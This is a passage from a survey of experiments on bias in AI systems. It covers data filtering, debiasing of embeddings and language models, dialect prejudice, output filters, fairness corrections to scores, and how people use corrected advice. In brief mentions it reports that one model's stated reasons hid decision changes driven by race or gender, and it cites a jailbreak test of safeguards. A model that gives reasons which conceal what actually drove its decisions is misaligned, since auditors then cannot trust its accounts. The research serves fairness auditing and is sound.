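OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with identical settings, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered version generally produced less explicit or violent content on request, as intended, but it was also more biased. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version produced more images of men than women, while the filtered version produced images of men almost exclusively.

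OpenAI suspected two causes. The original pictures may have shown women in sexual contexts more often, and the classifiers themselves may have been biased. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) repeated both possibilities. A count of caption words supported the idea that the filters had disproportionately removed images of women, since "woman" had become 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent.

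If the two words had started out equally common, those cuts would lower the share of "woman" only from 50% to 47.8%. The pictures of chief executives seem to have changed far more, perhaps because the filters removed more of some kinds of picture than others. An audit that finds a small overall loss in the data may therefore miss a large change in what a model produces.

To correct the imbalance, OpenAI reweighted the images that remained after filtering. Its illustration starts with equal numbers of cat and dog images and a filter that removes half of the cats and three quarters of the dogs. Counting each remaining dog image twice restores the balance. In the example with 10,000 photographs, each remaining photograph of a woman would need a weight of about 1.07.

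Real datasets have too many categories to balance by hand, so OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether a picture came from the filtered or the unfiltered set. The weight of a picture is

P(unfiltered) / P(filtered).

If the classifier gives a picture an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered set, the picture's weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier weak because a strong one might have learned the filter's exact rule instead of the broad categories that the filter had depleted.

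Reweighting brought the frequencies of "man" and "woman" to within about 1% of their original levels. The retrained model also behaved much more like the model trained on unfiltered data on the examples where OpenAI had noticed bias, though the company gave no counts. Reweighting only restores the balance of the unfiltered data, so if a model trained on that data drew too many male executives, the reweighted model would too. It also can't recover deleted images. If a filter has removed nearly every photograph of women swimming, reweighting will just make the model learn more from the few that are left.

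### Training with and without toxic text

The largest early comparison for language is by Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), which is small by current standards. For the toxicity filter they used Perspective API, a tool that rates text from 0 to 1 for insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity. They removed every document above a chosen score and tested how often the resulting models wrote toxic text, how well they recognised it, and how well they answered questions. The table gives changes relative to a model trained on unfiltered C4. (Their copy of C4 did not have the word-list filter.)

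| Documents removed | Text left | Toxic writing | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −9% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −35% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −52% | −5.2% | −2.7% |

On prompts about gender, race and religion, the strictest filter reduced the share of highly toxic continuations from 3.9% to 1.2%. This helps a developer who wants a model that insults fewer people, and the model loses fairly little general ability. Some of that loss may come from having less training text. But a developer building a tool to detect hate speech would be worse off, and so might the people the tool should protect. The models that recognised toxicity best were trained on data from which Longpre and colleagues had removed the *least* toxic documents.

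By contrast, a quality classifier that kept text resembling Wikipedia and books improved the models' answers but increased toxic writing by 7% to 11%. Books are well written but also contain a lot of swearing and sex. Similarly, Stranisci and Hardmeier found that one quality filter removed 45% of the sentences in the data but kept 69% of those that other filters had flagged as harmful. A company's report that it filtered for quality therefore does not mean that its model is safer.

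Longpre and colleagues used Perspective API both to choose what to remove and to score what the models wrote, which weakens their measurement of toxicity. The tool wrongly rates some neutral text as toxic. If it did so for harmless sentences about gay people, the filter would remove those sentences, the model would write fewer of them, and its toxicity score would improve. A better score could therefore mean that a model has stopped insulting a group or only that it has stopped mentioning the group. Longpre and colleagues cite earlier research in which detoxification, including data filtering, made models worse at handling text from underrepresented communities.

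### When toxic text makes correction easier

Developers now usually correct a model further after this first stage of training, before people use it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how filtering affects that later correction. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of C4 plus increasing amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for extreme content, up to 25% of the total. They trained each version twice to reduce the influence of chance.

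The next table shows toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about 13 demographic groups. Perspective API again assigned the scores. "Steering" means shifting the model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with toxicity while it generates text.

| Later correction | C4 only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
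| Training on good examples | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the model trained without it before correction, but less toxic after every kind of correction. Its advantage was small after training on good examples and large after steering. Strong steering also damaged general language ability, especially in the 4chan model, while weak steering did about the same damage to both. The benefit under steering began to shrink once 4chan text exceeded 10% of the training data.

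Li and colleagues explain this by how a model stores concepts. Each concept corresponds to a direction in the model's internal space, and there are more concepts than the space has dimensions, so directions overlap. They define the entanglement of concept i as

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j,

where each v is a direction of length one. A value of 0 means no overlap and 1 means that the concept shares its direction with another. In a toy model with four dimensions and twelve sequences to represent, a rare sequence became less entangled as the researchers added examples of it. If toxicity works the same way, a model that has seen little of it can't easily suppress it without disturbing something else. In line with this, simple classifiers reading Olmo's internal activity detected toxicity somewhat better in the version trained on 4chan.

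This is good evidence against the assumption that cleaner data always gives a cleaner model, but weaker evidence that developers should add hate speech to their data, because the models were small and the benefit depends on the correction staying in place. Li and colleagues cite research showing that later training tends to bypass a model's toxic mechanisms without removing them, and that even retraining for harmless purposes can bring them back. Anyone who removes the correction from the 4chan model is left with the version that scores 49.5. In a test with 200 prompts designed to break the safeguards, fewer attacks succeeded against the 4chan model under strong steering (38.5%, against 46%), but chance could explain the difference.

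### Recent evidence for filtering

The risk that someone will undo the correction is greatest for models that anyone can download and retrain. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues that filtering builds tamper-resistant safeguards into these models, which have less to recover if they never learned the material.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested filtering by trying to keep medical knowledge out of language models. They removed individual tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of whole documents, which better preserved the other abilities they wanted to keep. Filtering worked better on larger models, and the largest needed about 7,000 times as much computing power to learn medicine as well as an unfiltered model. Developers could still train the filtered models to behave as intended on medical topics, which does not fit easily with Li and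 colleagues' suggestion that a model needs to know a subject well to be corrected on it.

In a third experiment, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared models trained with and without text about AI. The experiment also added examples of AI behaving well. The filtered and unfiltered models differed slightly at first on tests of misaligned behaviour, but most of the difference disappeared after later training.

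These results may be compatible, because the researchers removed different things. After training on filtered data, a model can hardly pick up a large body of facts like medicine from a few examples, but it may quickly learn or unlearn toxicity, which is partly a manner of writing. If so, filtering works better for dangerous knowledge than for bias. Nobody has shown this directly, and Rathi and Radford did not test bias. Their more precise method could in principle remove a slur and keep the rest of a page in African American English, which would avoid much of the loss that Dodge and colleagues found.

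*Safety Pretraining* (2025) proposes another way to lose less information, by combining filtering with rewriting harmful passages to include an explanation of the harm. Rewriting would preserve facts that deletion loses, but it would still replace a group's own words with a machine's version.

Developers also filter training data to make models more capable. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 models trained on 172 billion selected tokens did better on eight tasks than models trained on a random selection. But *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that with enough computing power and limited text, training on all the text worked better than any filter it tested. Filtering therefore helps developers who can process only part of the available text, but hurts those who have enough computing power to use all of it. As computing power grows, the case for filtering may have to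 depend more on safety, where the evidence is mixed.

None of the studies here measured how filtering training data affected users. Such a study could give similar people models trained on filtered and unfiltered text, and record how often the models insulted them, refused a harmless request or misunderstood their dialect. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* (2022) comes closest. It reports that users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after OpenAI changed how the finished system handled prompts such as "firefighter", but this change did not alter the training data.

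## Experiments on correcting finished models and filtering their outputs

An organisation that buys or downloads a finished AI model cannot filter its training data, but it can train the model further, instruct it to be fair, block some of its answers or adjust its scores. Researchers have tested all of these methods, and much of their work examines whether a correction removes a bias or only hides it from the developers' tests. If the bias is only hidden, the system passes its audit but still treats people as it did before.

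### Removing gender from word embeddings

Early evidence came from word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers (a vector), so that words with similar uses have similar numbers. Embeddings pick up stereotypes from the text they learn from. Asked to complete "man is to computer programmer as woman is to", one well-known embedding produced "homemaker". Researchers measured a word's gender bias by how far its vector leans towards "he" or "she":

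bias(w) = w · (he − she)

A common correction set this number to zero for every word except those that are gendered by definition, such as "mother". After that, "nurse" was no closer to "she" than to "he".

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether the correction had removed the gender information. They took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words by the original measure and used software to sort their corrected vectors into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters matched the original leanings for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the correction. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 corrected words, and it predicted the original leanings of 4,000 others with 89% accuracy. With another correction method, which gathers gender information into a single number that developers can drop, the classifier's accuracy was 97%.

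The corrections had changed how words related to "he" and "she" but had barely changed how they related to each other. "Nurse" was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Gonen and Goldberg worried that a résumé screener trained on past hiring decisions could learn to favor the words in one cluster, even though the official measure of bias was zero. They did not build such a screener, so the experiment shows that discrimination is still possible with a corrected embedding, but not how much would result.

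### Names and dialect

Chatbot developers commonly train their models on human feedback, in which people compare answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) examined how this training affects racial stereotypes. They gave language models 2,019 tweets in African American English, along with translations into standard American English ("I be so happy" became "I am so happy"), and asked what the writer was like, without mentioning race. They also compared unrelated tweets in the two dialects and found similar results.

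The experiment covered 12 versions of five models, the newest of which was GPT-4. In hypothetical trials where a tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1% of those who wrote in standard English. When told that the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of the first group and 22.8% of the second. They also matched writers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. No court decides cases this way, but the trials differed only in the dialect of the tweet, and in the matched pairs the tweets also had the same meaning.

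Hofmann and colleagues tested the effect of human feedback by comparing GPT-3, which was trained without it, with its successor, GPT-3.5. The table shows how favourable each model's most strongly associated adjectives were, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked directly about African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Shown text in African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

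The direct answers improved a lot, but the change in the second row is small enough to be chance. The training seems to have neither reduced nor worsened the dialect prejudice, though the two models may also differ in ways unrelated to human feedback. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that the prejudice remained because common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally.

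Newer models show the same split. Between January and March 2026, Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, yes-or-no questions about short texts. Replacing a white name with a Black one in a biography made the models, on average, 3 percentage points more likely to judge the person hireable. Rewriting a self-introduction in African American English made them 31 points less likely to do so. The direction of each effect was the same in all 19 models.

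Törnberg suggests that developers corrected the bias auditors most often look for, a lower rating for a Black name on an otherwise identical résumé. This is plausible, though the experiment did not compare models before and after training. The results of *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) fit this explanation. The study tested 14 models with over 24,000 pairs of applications each and found that OpenAI's 2023 model favoured white names by 2.1 percentage points, a 2024 model favoured Black names by 0.6 points, and a 2026 model showed no gap. An employer who ran only this test in 2026 could reasonably conclude that the problem had been solved.

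It is less clear how much the dialect result matters for hiring. Few people write a résumé in dialect, although some employers screen applicants' social-media posts. Törnberg's dialect test also used only 35 pairs of texts. And a model's rating of a sentence as unprofessional might match the judgment of many employers, though applicants rejected because of that rating would still be harmed.

The preference for standard English also affects what models write. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that for all six models, a standard-English continuation was more predictable than one in African American English, even when the preceding text was in African American English. Results varied more when the models had to choose between two endings. Phi-4 chose the standard one 60% of the time, while Gemma-3 matched the writer's dialect 63% of the time.

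### Passing one bias test and failing another

Names and dialect are different cues, but a model can also pass one test and fail another on the same cue, depending on the question. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) first gave GPT-4 standard bias tests, and it did very well. When a question could be answered only by relying on a stereotype, GPT-4 correctly replied 98% of the time that it lacked information.

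They then adapted the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to measure people's automatic associations. The model gets a list of words and has to write one of two names, such as Ben or Julia, next to each. The score is roughly

(share of career words given to Ben) + (share of family words given to Julia) − 1.

If Ben gets six of seven career words and Julia gets five of seven family words, the score is 6/7 + 5/7 − 1 ≈ 0.57. Random answers would average 0, and a perfectly stereotyped set would score 1. Bai and colleagues found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes across eight models. In one example, GPT-4 put "white" next to all eight pleasant words and "black" next to all eight unpleasant ones.

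The researchers also tested decisions, because biased answers in a word test harm nobody directly. For instance, they had a model write short profiles of a Black and a white candidate, then recommend one for an executive job and the other for a secretarial job. GPT-4 tended to recommend the white candidate for the executive job. The bias in decisions was weaker than in the word test but still present for 19 stereotypes. This result conflicts with Törnberg's finding on names. The difference may be partly due to the models, which are from different years, and partly due to the task. A model can rate two people as equally hireable and still give one of them the better job whenever it has to choose.

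In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the word test on newer models. They used 15 of the stereotypes and ran the models with and without reasoning (writing out intermediate steps before answering).

| Model family | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude | 0.59 | 0.18 |
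| Gemini | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The GPT row compares two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3, so reasoning may not account for all of the drop. The Claude row compares one model with itself, so it is better evidence of reasoning's effect.

Apsel and Jones then tried words with no social meaning. "Cause", for example, is neutral but tends to appear near words like "damage". Reasoning did not weaken these associations, so it probably gives some models the chance to recognise a stereotype and avoid it, rather than erasing what they have learned about which words go together. This would also explain why reasoning helped most with race and guilt, a notorious stereotype, and least with skin tone, where "dark" and "light" have many innocent uses. An association that remains in the model makes no difference to a job applicant if the model also avoids it in real decisions.

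### Instructions and edits in hiring

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) report experiments suggesting that this condition is hard to meet. They asked models to screen real résumés, varying only the signs of a candidate's race and gender, and always included an instruction not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the instruction kept the gaps between groups close to zero.

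They then added the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, as a real employer might. With details from Meta's page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash selected Black candidates for interviews 6 to 9 percentage points more often than white candidates with the same résumés. For Mistral Small, a model that anyone can download, the gap rose from 2 to 11 points. The models also favoured women over men, but by a smaller margin. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

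Asking the three commercial models to reason first removed the gap, but the gap returned when Karvonen and Marks told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (They used an older Claude model for this test because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone.) Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's race or gender changed, but its stated reasons never mentioned either, so an auditor would not have found the problem by reading them.

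Karvonen and Marks had more success with changing the model's internal activity. As a model reads a résumé, each of its layers represents the text as vectors. The researchers averaged these vectors over texts about Black people and over texts about white people, and the difference between the two averages gave them a direction, u, that stands for race. They then moved every vector v to the midpoint b along that direction:

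v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

If the texts about white people average 3 along this direction and those about Black people average 1, the midpoint is 2. The edit moves the vector for a résumé at 2.8 down to 2 and the vector for one at 1.3 up to 2, without changing either vector in other directions. Karvonen and Marks did this for race and gender in every layer.

The edit usually reduced the gaps in the four downloadable models to below 1 percentage point, and they never exceeded 2.5 points, even with the realistic prompts. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership in an alumni group at a historically Black college. Scores on a test of general knowledge fell by less than half a point for two of the models, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for two versions of Gemma-3.

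The edit probably kept working across contexts because it acts on a representation of race that seems to stay much the same from one prompt to the next, so it does not depend on how a model interprets an instruction each time. Karvonen and Marks found the directions using artificial texts and tested them on real résumés, so the correction was not simply fitted to the test. But they also cite a similar earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan that removed only about half of the bias and worked poorly when the prompt's wording changed.

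Like the method Gonen and Goldberg criticised, this one neutralises a single direction. Gonen and Goldberg tested whether gender could still be recovered afterwards. Karvonen and Marks instead tested whether decisions changed, which is closer to what matters for harm, though a classifier might still be able to recover race from their edited models. The edit covered only Black and white, and male and female, candidates. Nobody tried it on dialect, where the gaps in the other experiments were much larger. It also requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial chatbot do not have.

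### What output filters block

A customer without that access can still use a filter that scores each of the model's answers for toxicity and blocks those above a threshold. In another version, the model writes several answers and the user sees the one with the lowest score. Websites use similar filters on messages that people write.

A filter can let through equal amounts of abuse from two groups and still wrongly block more harmless messages from one of them. In this invented example, people send 1,000 messages in each of two dialects, and 20 in each are abusive. The filter catches 90% of the abusive messages in both, but it wrongly blocks 4% of the harmless messages in dialect A and 1% of those in dialect B.

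| | Dialect A | Dialect B |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive, blocked | 18 | 18 |
| Abusive, let through | 2 | 2 |
| Harmless, blocked | 39 | 10 |
| Share of blocked messages that were harmless | 68% | 36% |

An auditor who looked only at the messages that got through would find two abusive ones in each dialect and no sign of unfairness. The auditor needs the blocked messages to see the difference between the dialects.

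In 2021, Xu, Pathak and colleagues found in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* that methods for steering models away from toxic text also made them worse at handling African American English and mentions of minority groups. They traced this to misleading patterns in the labelled examples the methods had learned from. Welbl and colleagues reported a similar loss that year in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. They also found that after strong corrections, human readers often disagreed when an automatic tool still rated a text as highly toxic. Tightening the filter further at that point would remove a good deal of text that people found acceptable.

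Törnberg again provides the closest recent measurement. When the same messages were written in both dialects, 18 of the 19 models were more likely to label the African American English version toxic, by 9 percentage points on average. Törnberg used only 20 pairs of messages and did not test a deployed filter. But companies increasingly use language models to moderate content, and a filter built on one of these models could well show the same gap.

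Refusals work like a filter inside the model, and they complicate audits. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only 70% of the questions in Törnberg's experiment with names, because its safety system blocked many questions about negative traits. Refusing to say whether a named person is lazy is surely better than giving a stereotyped answer, but Törnberg left the missing answers out of the analysis, so the measured gap describes only the questions the model answered.

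### Adjusting scores without access to the model

Many public bodies buy predictive scores from vendors who keep the model secret, so they can change only what they do with the scores. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six methods for doing this on student records from a public college in Ontario, Canada.

The college uses an early warning system to predict which new students will complete their programmes, and advisors contact those it flags as at risk. McConvey and colleagues could not experiment on the vendor's system, so they built a similar model from 168,550 student records and treated it as if they could not see inside it. The correction methods therefore had to work mainly with the model's scores, the students' groups and past outcomes. The researchers reported results for 42,138 students whose records they had not used to build the model or set up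 the corrections.

The system can miss a struggling student (defined here as one who withdrew, failed or transferred), who then never appears on an advisor's list. It can also flag a student who would have succeeded anyway, which takes an advisor's time and may stigmatise the student. The table shows how often each mistake happened to domestic and international students.

| Method | Struggling, missed: domestic | Struggling, missed: international | Successful, flagged: domestic | Successful, flagged: international |
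|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness method | 43.8% | 56.3% | 7.9% | 1.9% |
| GetFair | 49.9% | 56.4% | 5.2% | 1.9% |
| Decoupled classifiers | 43.8% | 56.3% | 7.9% | 1.9% |
| Reject option | 38.4% | 58.2% | 11.7% | 1.7% |
| Modification with bias scores | 43.8% | 55.1% | 7.9% | 2.2% |
| Bias mitigation | 43.8% | 77.3% | 7.9% | 1.0% |
| Conformal prediction | 16.4% | 8.7% | 37.1% | 50.0% |

Two of the methods could do little. GetFair looks for one better cut-off for everybody, which cannot do much about groups with very different scores. It mostly led the system to miss more domestic students. Decoupled classifiers rescale the scores separately for each group, but the scores were already calibrated, so the method changed no predictions for domestic or international students.

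The most serious failures came from *reject option* and *bias mitigation*. Reject option changes only predictions with a score between 0.4 and 0.6. Within that range, it predicts success for students from the disadvantaged group and failure for everyone else. Bias mitigation estimates how a student's prediction would differ if the student belonged to another group, and changes the prediction if the difference is large. Both methods require a designated disadvantaged group, and the researchers simply used the smallest one.

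The rule caused no obvious problem for gender and age, because the smallest group also had the lowest predicted success. But international students were the smaller group, and the model already predicted success for 92% of them, compared with 76% of domestic students, so both methods widened the gap. Bias mitigation changed the predictions of 706 students, all international. The published error rates imply that about 580 of them were struggling students whom the system had flagged correctly and who would now drop off the advisors' lists.

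McConvey and colleagues then set both methods to help the group with the lower predicted success instead. Reject option now narrowed the gap from 16 percentage points to 9, but the share of struggling domestic students whom the system missed rose from 44% to 50%. Bias mitigation had no effect, because its other settings also assumed that the disadvantaged group was the smaller one.

This points to a problem beyond the choice of group. The methods treat a prediction of success as a benefit, as a loan approval usually is. That prediction does benefit a student who will do well, because it avoids a needless intervention, but a struggling student who is predicted to succeed gets no help. Giving any group more "favourable" predictions can therefore hurt the members who most need support.

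The results for gender show this even more clearly. *Modification with bias scores* changes selected predictions until a chosen gap is small enough. McConvey and colleagues used it to equalise the shares of successful men and successful women whom the system correctly predicted would succeed. It reduced that gap from 3.5 percentage points to 0.3 by predicting success for nearly everyone. As a result, the share of struggling students whom the system flagged fell from 44% to 16% for women and from 59% to 27% for men.

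This is the clearest case of what McConvey and colleagues call *fairness theatre*, in which the measures on an institution's dashboard converge while the errors that affect people stay the same or get worse. The term fits the failures with international students less well, because the gap in predicted success grew and a dashboard that showed it would have revealed the mistake.

*Conformal prediction* did the opposite and flagged about half of every group. McConvey and colleagues describe this as equalising harm, which seems a little too harsh. The method missed far fewer struggling students than any other, and a college with enough advisors might consider that worthwhile, but few colleges have enough. In the researchers' example of 15 advisors and 3,000 new students, each advisor would have about 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term, compared with about 35 at the original flagging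 rate of about 18%.

None of the methods could do much for very small groups. The test data contained 42 students whose gender was recorded as unknown, a category that combined non-binary students with those who had not answered. Of these, 18 were successful, and three of the methods raised the number of them that the system recognised from 12 (67%) to 13 (72%).

Calibration, which most people would regard as a routine technical step, also affected the two groups unequally. The share of struggling students the model missed rose from 37% to 44% among domestic students and from 41% to 56% among international students. The gap roughly tripled, from 4 percentage points to 12.5, though McConvey and colleagues say it widened slightly. An institution that checks only the steps labelled as fairness corrections would not notice this change.

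The study covers one college, and the researchers could not check whether their model makes the same errors as the vendor's. They also wrote their own versions of the six methods and adapted several of them, so the originals would not necessarily fail in the same ways. A college could have avoided reject option's particular mistake by choosing the disadvantaged group itself. The records had no data on race or disability, and some past students may have completed their programmes only because an advisor helped them. Above all, nobody observed what advisors would do with the corrected lists. The exact percentages may not recur elsewhere, but the general lesson is more likely to apply because it follows from how the methods work. They redistribute errors, and someone who knows the setting has to decide which errors matter.

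### Moving a corrected model to another hospital

Even a well-chosen correction is fitted to its developers' data and may not work elsewhere. Suppose a hospital finds that a system for reading X-rays misses more cases among women, and equalizes the detection rates by lowering the cut-off for women from 0.5 to 0.4. A second hospital adopts the system and keeps both cut-offs. If its scanners produce scores for women that are 0.1 higher, the lower cut-off is unnecessary there and will cause false alarms among women. If they produce lower scores, the old gap will return.

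*Bias in medical AI* (Cross, Choma and Onofrey, 2024), a review of the field, points out that a medical model can perform worse on patients outside the population it was trained on, and that the drop can be larger for some groups than for others. It describes melanoma detection systems that were trained mainly on pictures of light skin and did worse on darker skin, including in real use.

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether bias corrections still work when a model is used in a new place. They studied models for X-rays, skin conditions and eye disease, and used chest X-rays from six datasets around the world. Models can infer a patient's demographic group from a medical image and use it as a shortcut to a diagnosis. Correcting for these shortcuts closed the gaps between groups on data like the training data,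 but the models that were fairest on that data were often no longer the fairest on data from elsewhere. Models whose internal representations contained less information about the patient's group tended to do better in new places.

Karvonen and Marks found something similar in hiring. In both experiments, the corrections that still worked in new conditions reduced the model's use of group information, while those that failed had been tuned to work well in one setting. The parallel is only suggestive because the systems are so different. Also, a model that encodes less about race by one measure may still encode it in another way, as Gonen and Goldberg showed for gender.

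General-purpose chatbots make the problem harder because their developers cannot know every setting where people will use them. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* that researchers still understand little about how a developer's choices affect fairness in later uses. They want developers to study this and disclose whom they supply, and organisations that deploy the models to run their own tests.

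A hospital that follows this advice may have too few patients to get a clear answer. If 50 of its patients from one group have the disease and the system detects 40 of them, the detection rate is 80%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

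## Experiments with the people who use corrected systems

In hospitals, colleges and personnel departments, a person usually makes the final decision after seeing the system's score. Correcting the score helps patients or applicants only if it changes that person's decisions.

Suppose a screening tool recommends 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women for interview, and its developer corrects it to recommend 50 of each. The manager who uses it invites 90% of the men it recommends but only 70% of the women. She also invites 20% of the men it rejects and 10% of the women. (The numbers are invented.)

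| | Men | Women, before correction | Women, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| Recommended and invited | 45 | 28 | 35 |
| Not recommended but invited | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| All invited | 55 | 34 | 40 |

The impact ratio of the recommendations rises from 0.8 to 1.0, so the tool now passes an audit easily, but the impact ratio of the invitations rises only from 0.62 to 0.73. If a is the share of recommended people whom the manager invites, and b is the share of rejected people whom she invites, then each extra recommendation produces a − b extra invitations. For the women this is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, so ten more recommendations lead to six more invitations. The value of a − b is 1 for a manager who always follows the tool and 0 for one who ignores it, in which case correcting the tool doesn't change her invitations.

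*Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) reported an early controlled experiment in which people judged the risk posed by criminal defendants, some with the help of a risk score. According to *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025), participants followed the score selectively, often in ways that amplified existing biases. The abstract of a later NeurIPS talk on the work, *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, adds that the scores made participants more averse to risk. Because the participants were not judges, the experiment showed only that such effects were possible, and researchers then had to look for them elsewhere.

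### When people follow the advice closely

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people online to choose candidates for interview. In each of four rounds, a participant had four minutes to pick three of five men. Two qualified candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and earlier raters had judged all four work histories about equally good. The fifth candidate was unqualified and was included to catch inattentive participants. Anyone who picked only qualified candidates had to choose two from one group and one from the other.

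Participants had no advice in the first round. In the other rounds, they saw recommendations from a simulated AI whose bias the researchers controlled. The researchers based the moderate level of bias on the preferences of real language models ranking résumés. The table gives the results for high-status jobs.

| Advice | Share of recommendations favouring white candidates | Participants who chose mostly white candidates |
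|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% |
| Only white candidates recommended | 100% | 90% |
| No white candidates recommended | 0% | 9% |

Between the two extremes, the participants' choices moved by 81 percentage points, equivalent to an a − b of about 0.8. For low-status jobs, a − b was about 0.7. When the advice was severely biased against white candidates, it influenced even people who rated it as poor.

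This result is evidence against relying on human reviewers to catch a biased system, but it supports mitigation. Participants who received neutral advice treated the groups about equally, so correcting the AI would have corrected the decisions in this setting.

However, the advice was easy to follow in this setting. The candidates were nearly interchangeable, so a recommendation could break the tie, and participants lost nothing by accepting it. Real recruiters may know more about the job and have more reason to disagree. Wilson and colleagues also had to discard about a third of the rounds, partly because of inattentive participants and partly because of an error in some of the recommendations.

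The researchers tried one possible remedy, a test of unconscious associations between race and status, which some employers use in bias training. Taking the test before the screening task seemed to make people up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so employers should not rely on this remedy.

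### When the score hardly matters

Admissions officers at a selective American university behaved very differently. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) built two models that predicted admission about equally well but were trained on slightly different past data. More than 70% of applicants fell in a different tenth of the ranking under one model than under the other. For each of 19,545 applications in the 2021–22 cycle, officers saw the score from one of the two models, chosen at random.

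Applicants who happened to get the more favourable score were not meaningfully more likely to be admitted, even when the models disagreed a lot. Admissions officers also read essays and recommendation letters, and the university had introduced the score mainly to help them decide where to focus.

That protects applicants from an arbitrary choice of model, but it probably also limits what a fairness correction could achieve. If officers barely react when one applicant's score rises, they may not react when a developer raises the scores of a whole group. But the disagreements between the two models were scattered across individuals, and officers might notice a shift that affected many similar applicants. The experiment also could not measure the effect of having a score, since every application came with one.

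A trial can change how closely people follow a score. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, discuss a trial in Wisconsin in which one judge saw risk scores only for even-numbered cases. Lee and colleagues report that the scores had little effect on the judge's decisions. But a judge who wants to treat all defendants consistently might ignore a score that is available in only half the cases. In one of Raji and Liu's models, the judge starts to follow scores only when they appear in more than a certain share of cases. If that share were 60%, a trial that showed scores in half the cases would find no effect, even though showing them in every case could change many decisions.

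In one of Raji and Liu's other models, people with limited time follow fewer warnings as the number of warnings grows. College advisors might therefore start ignoring flags if a correction flagged half of all students, as one method did in McConvey and colleagues' test. In another model, people lose trust as they see more errors, so a correction that makes a tool less accurate could also make people less likely to follow it. Both models rest on assumptions from psychology, and Raji and Liu explored them with simulations rather than a new trial.

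### Equal visibility and unequal shortlists

Recruiting software often ranks applicants instead of recommending some of them. Developers of "fair ranking" methods try to give each group equal visibility because they assume that applicants near the top of the list get more attention and therefore more interviews.

Fabris, Rus and colleagues (2025), in *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?*, tested that assumption with 142 crowdworkers in Europe. The crowdworkers shortlisted one or three candidates from ranked lists of 10 or 20 fictional people with European or non-European names. One ranking sorted candidates by suitability for the job, which other crowdworkers had rated without seeing names. A discriminatory ranking moved candidates with European names up, and a positive-action ranking used the same method to move those with non-European names up.

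The researchers measured the gap in shortlisting rates as

(European rate − non-European rate) / (larger of the two rates).

When Europeans do better, this is simply one minus the impact ratio.

| Ranking | More visible group | Average gap | Gap where people relied heavily on rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory | Europeans | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| By suitability | About equal | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Positive action | Non-Europeans | 0.01 | 0.02 |

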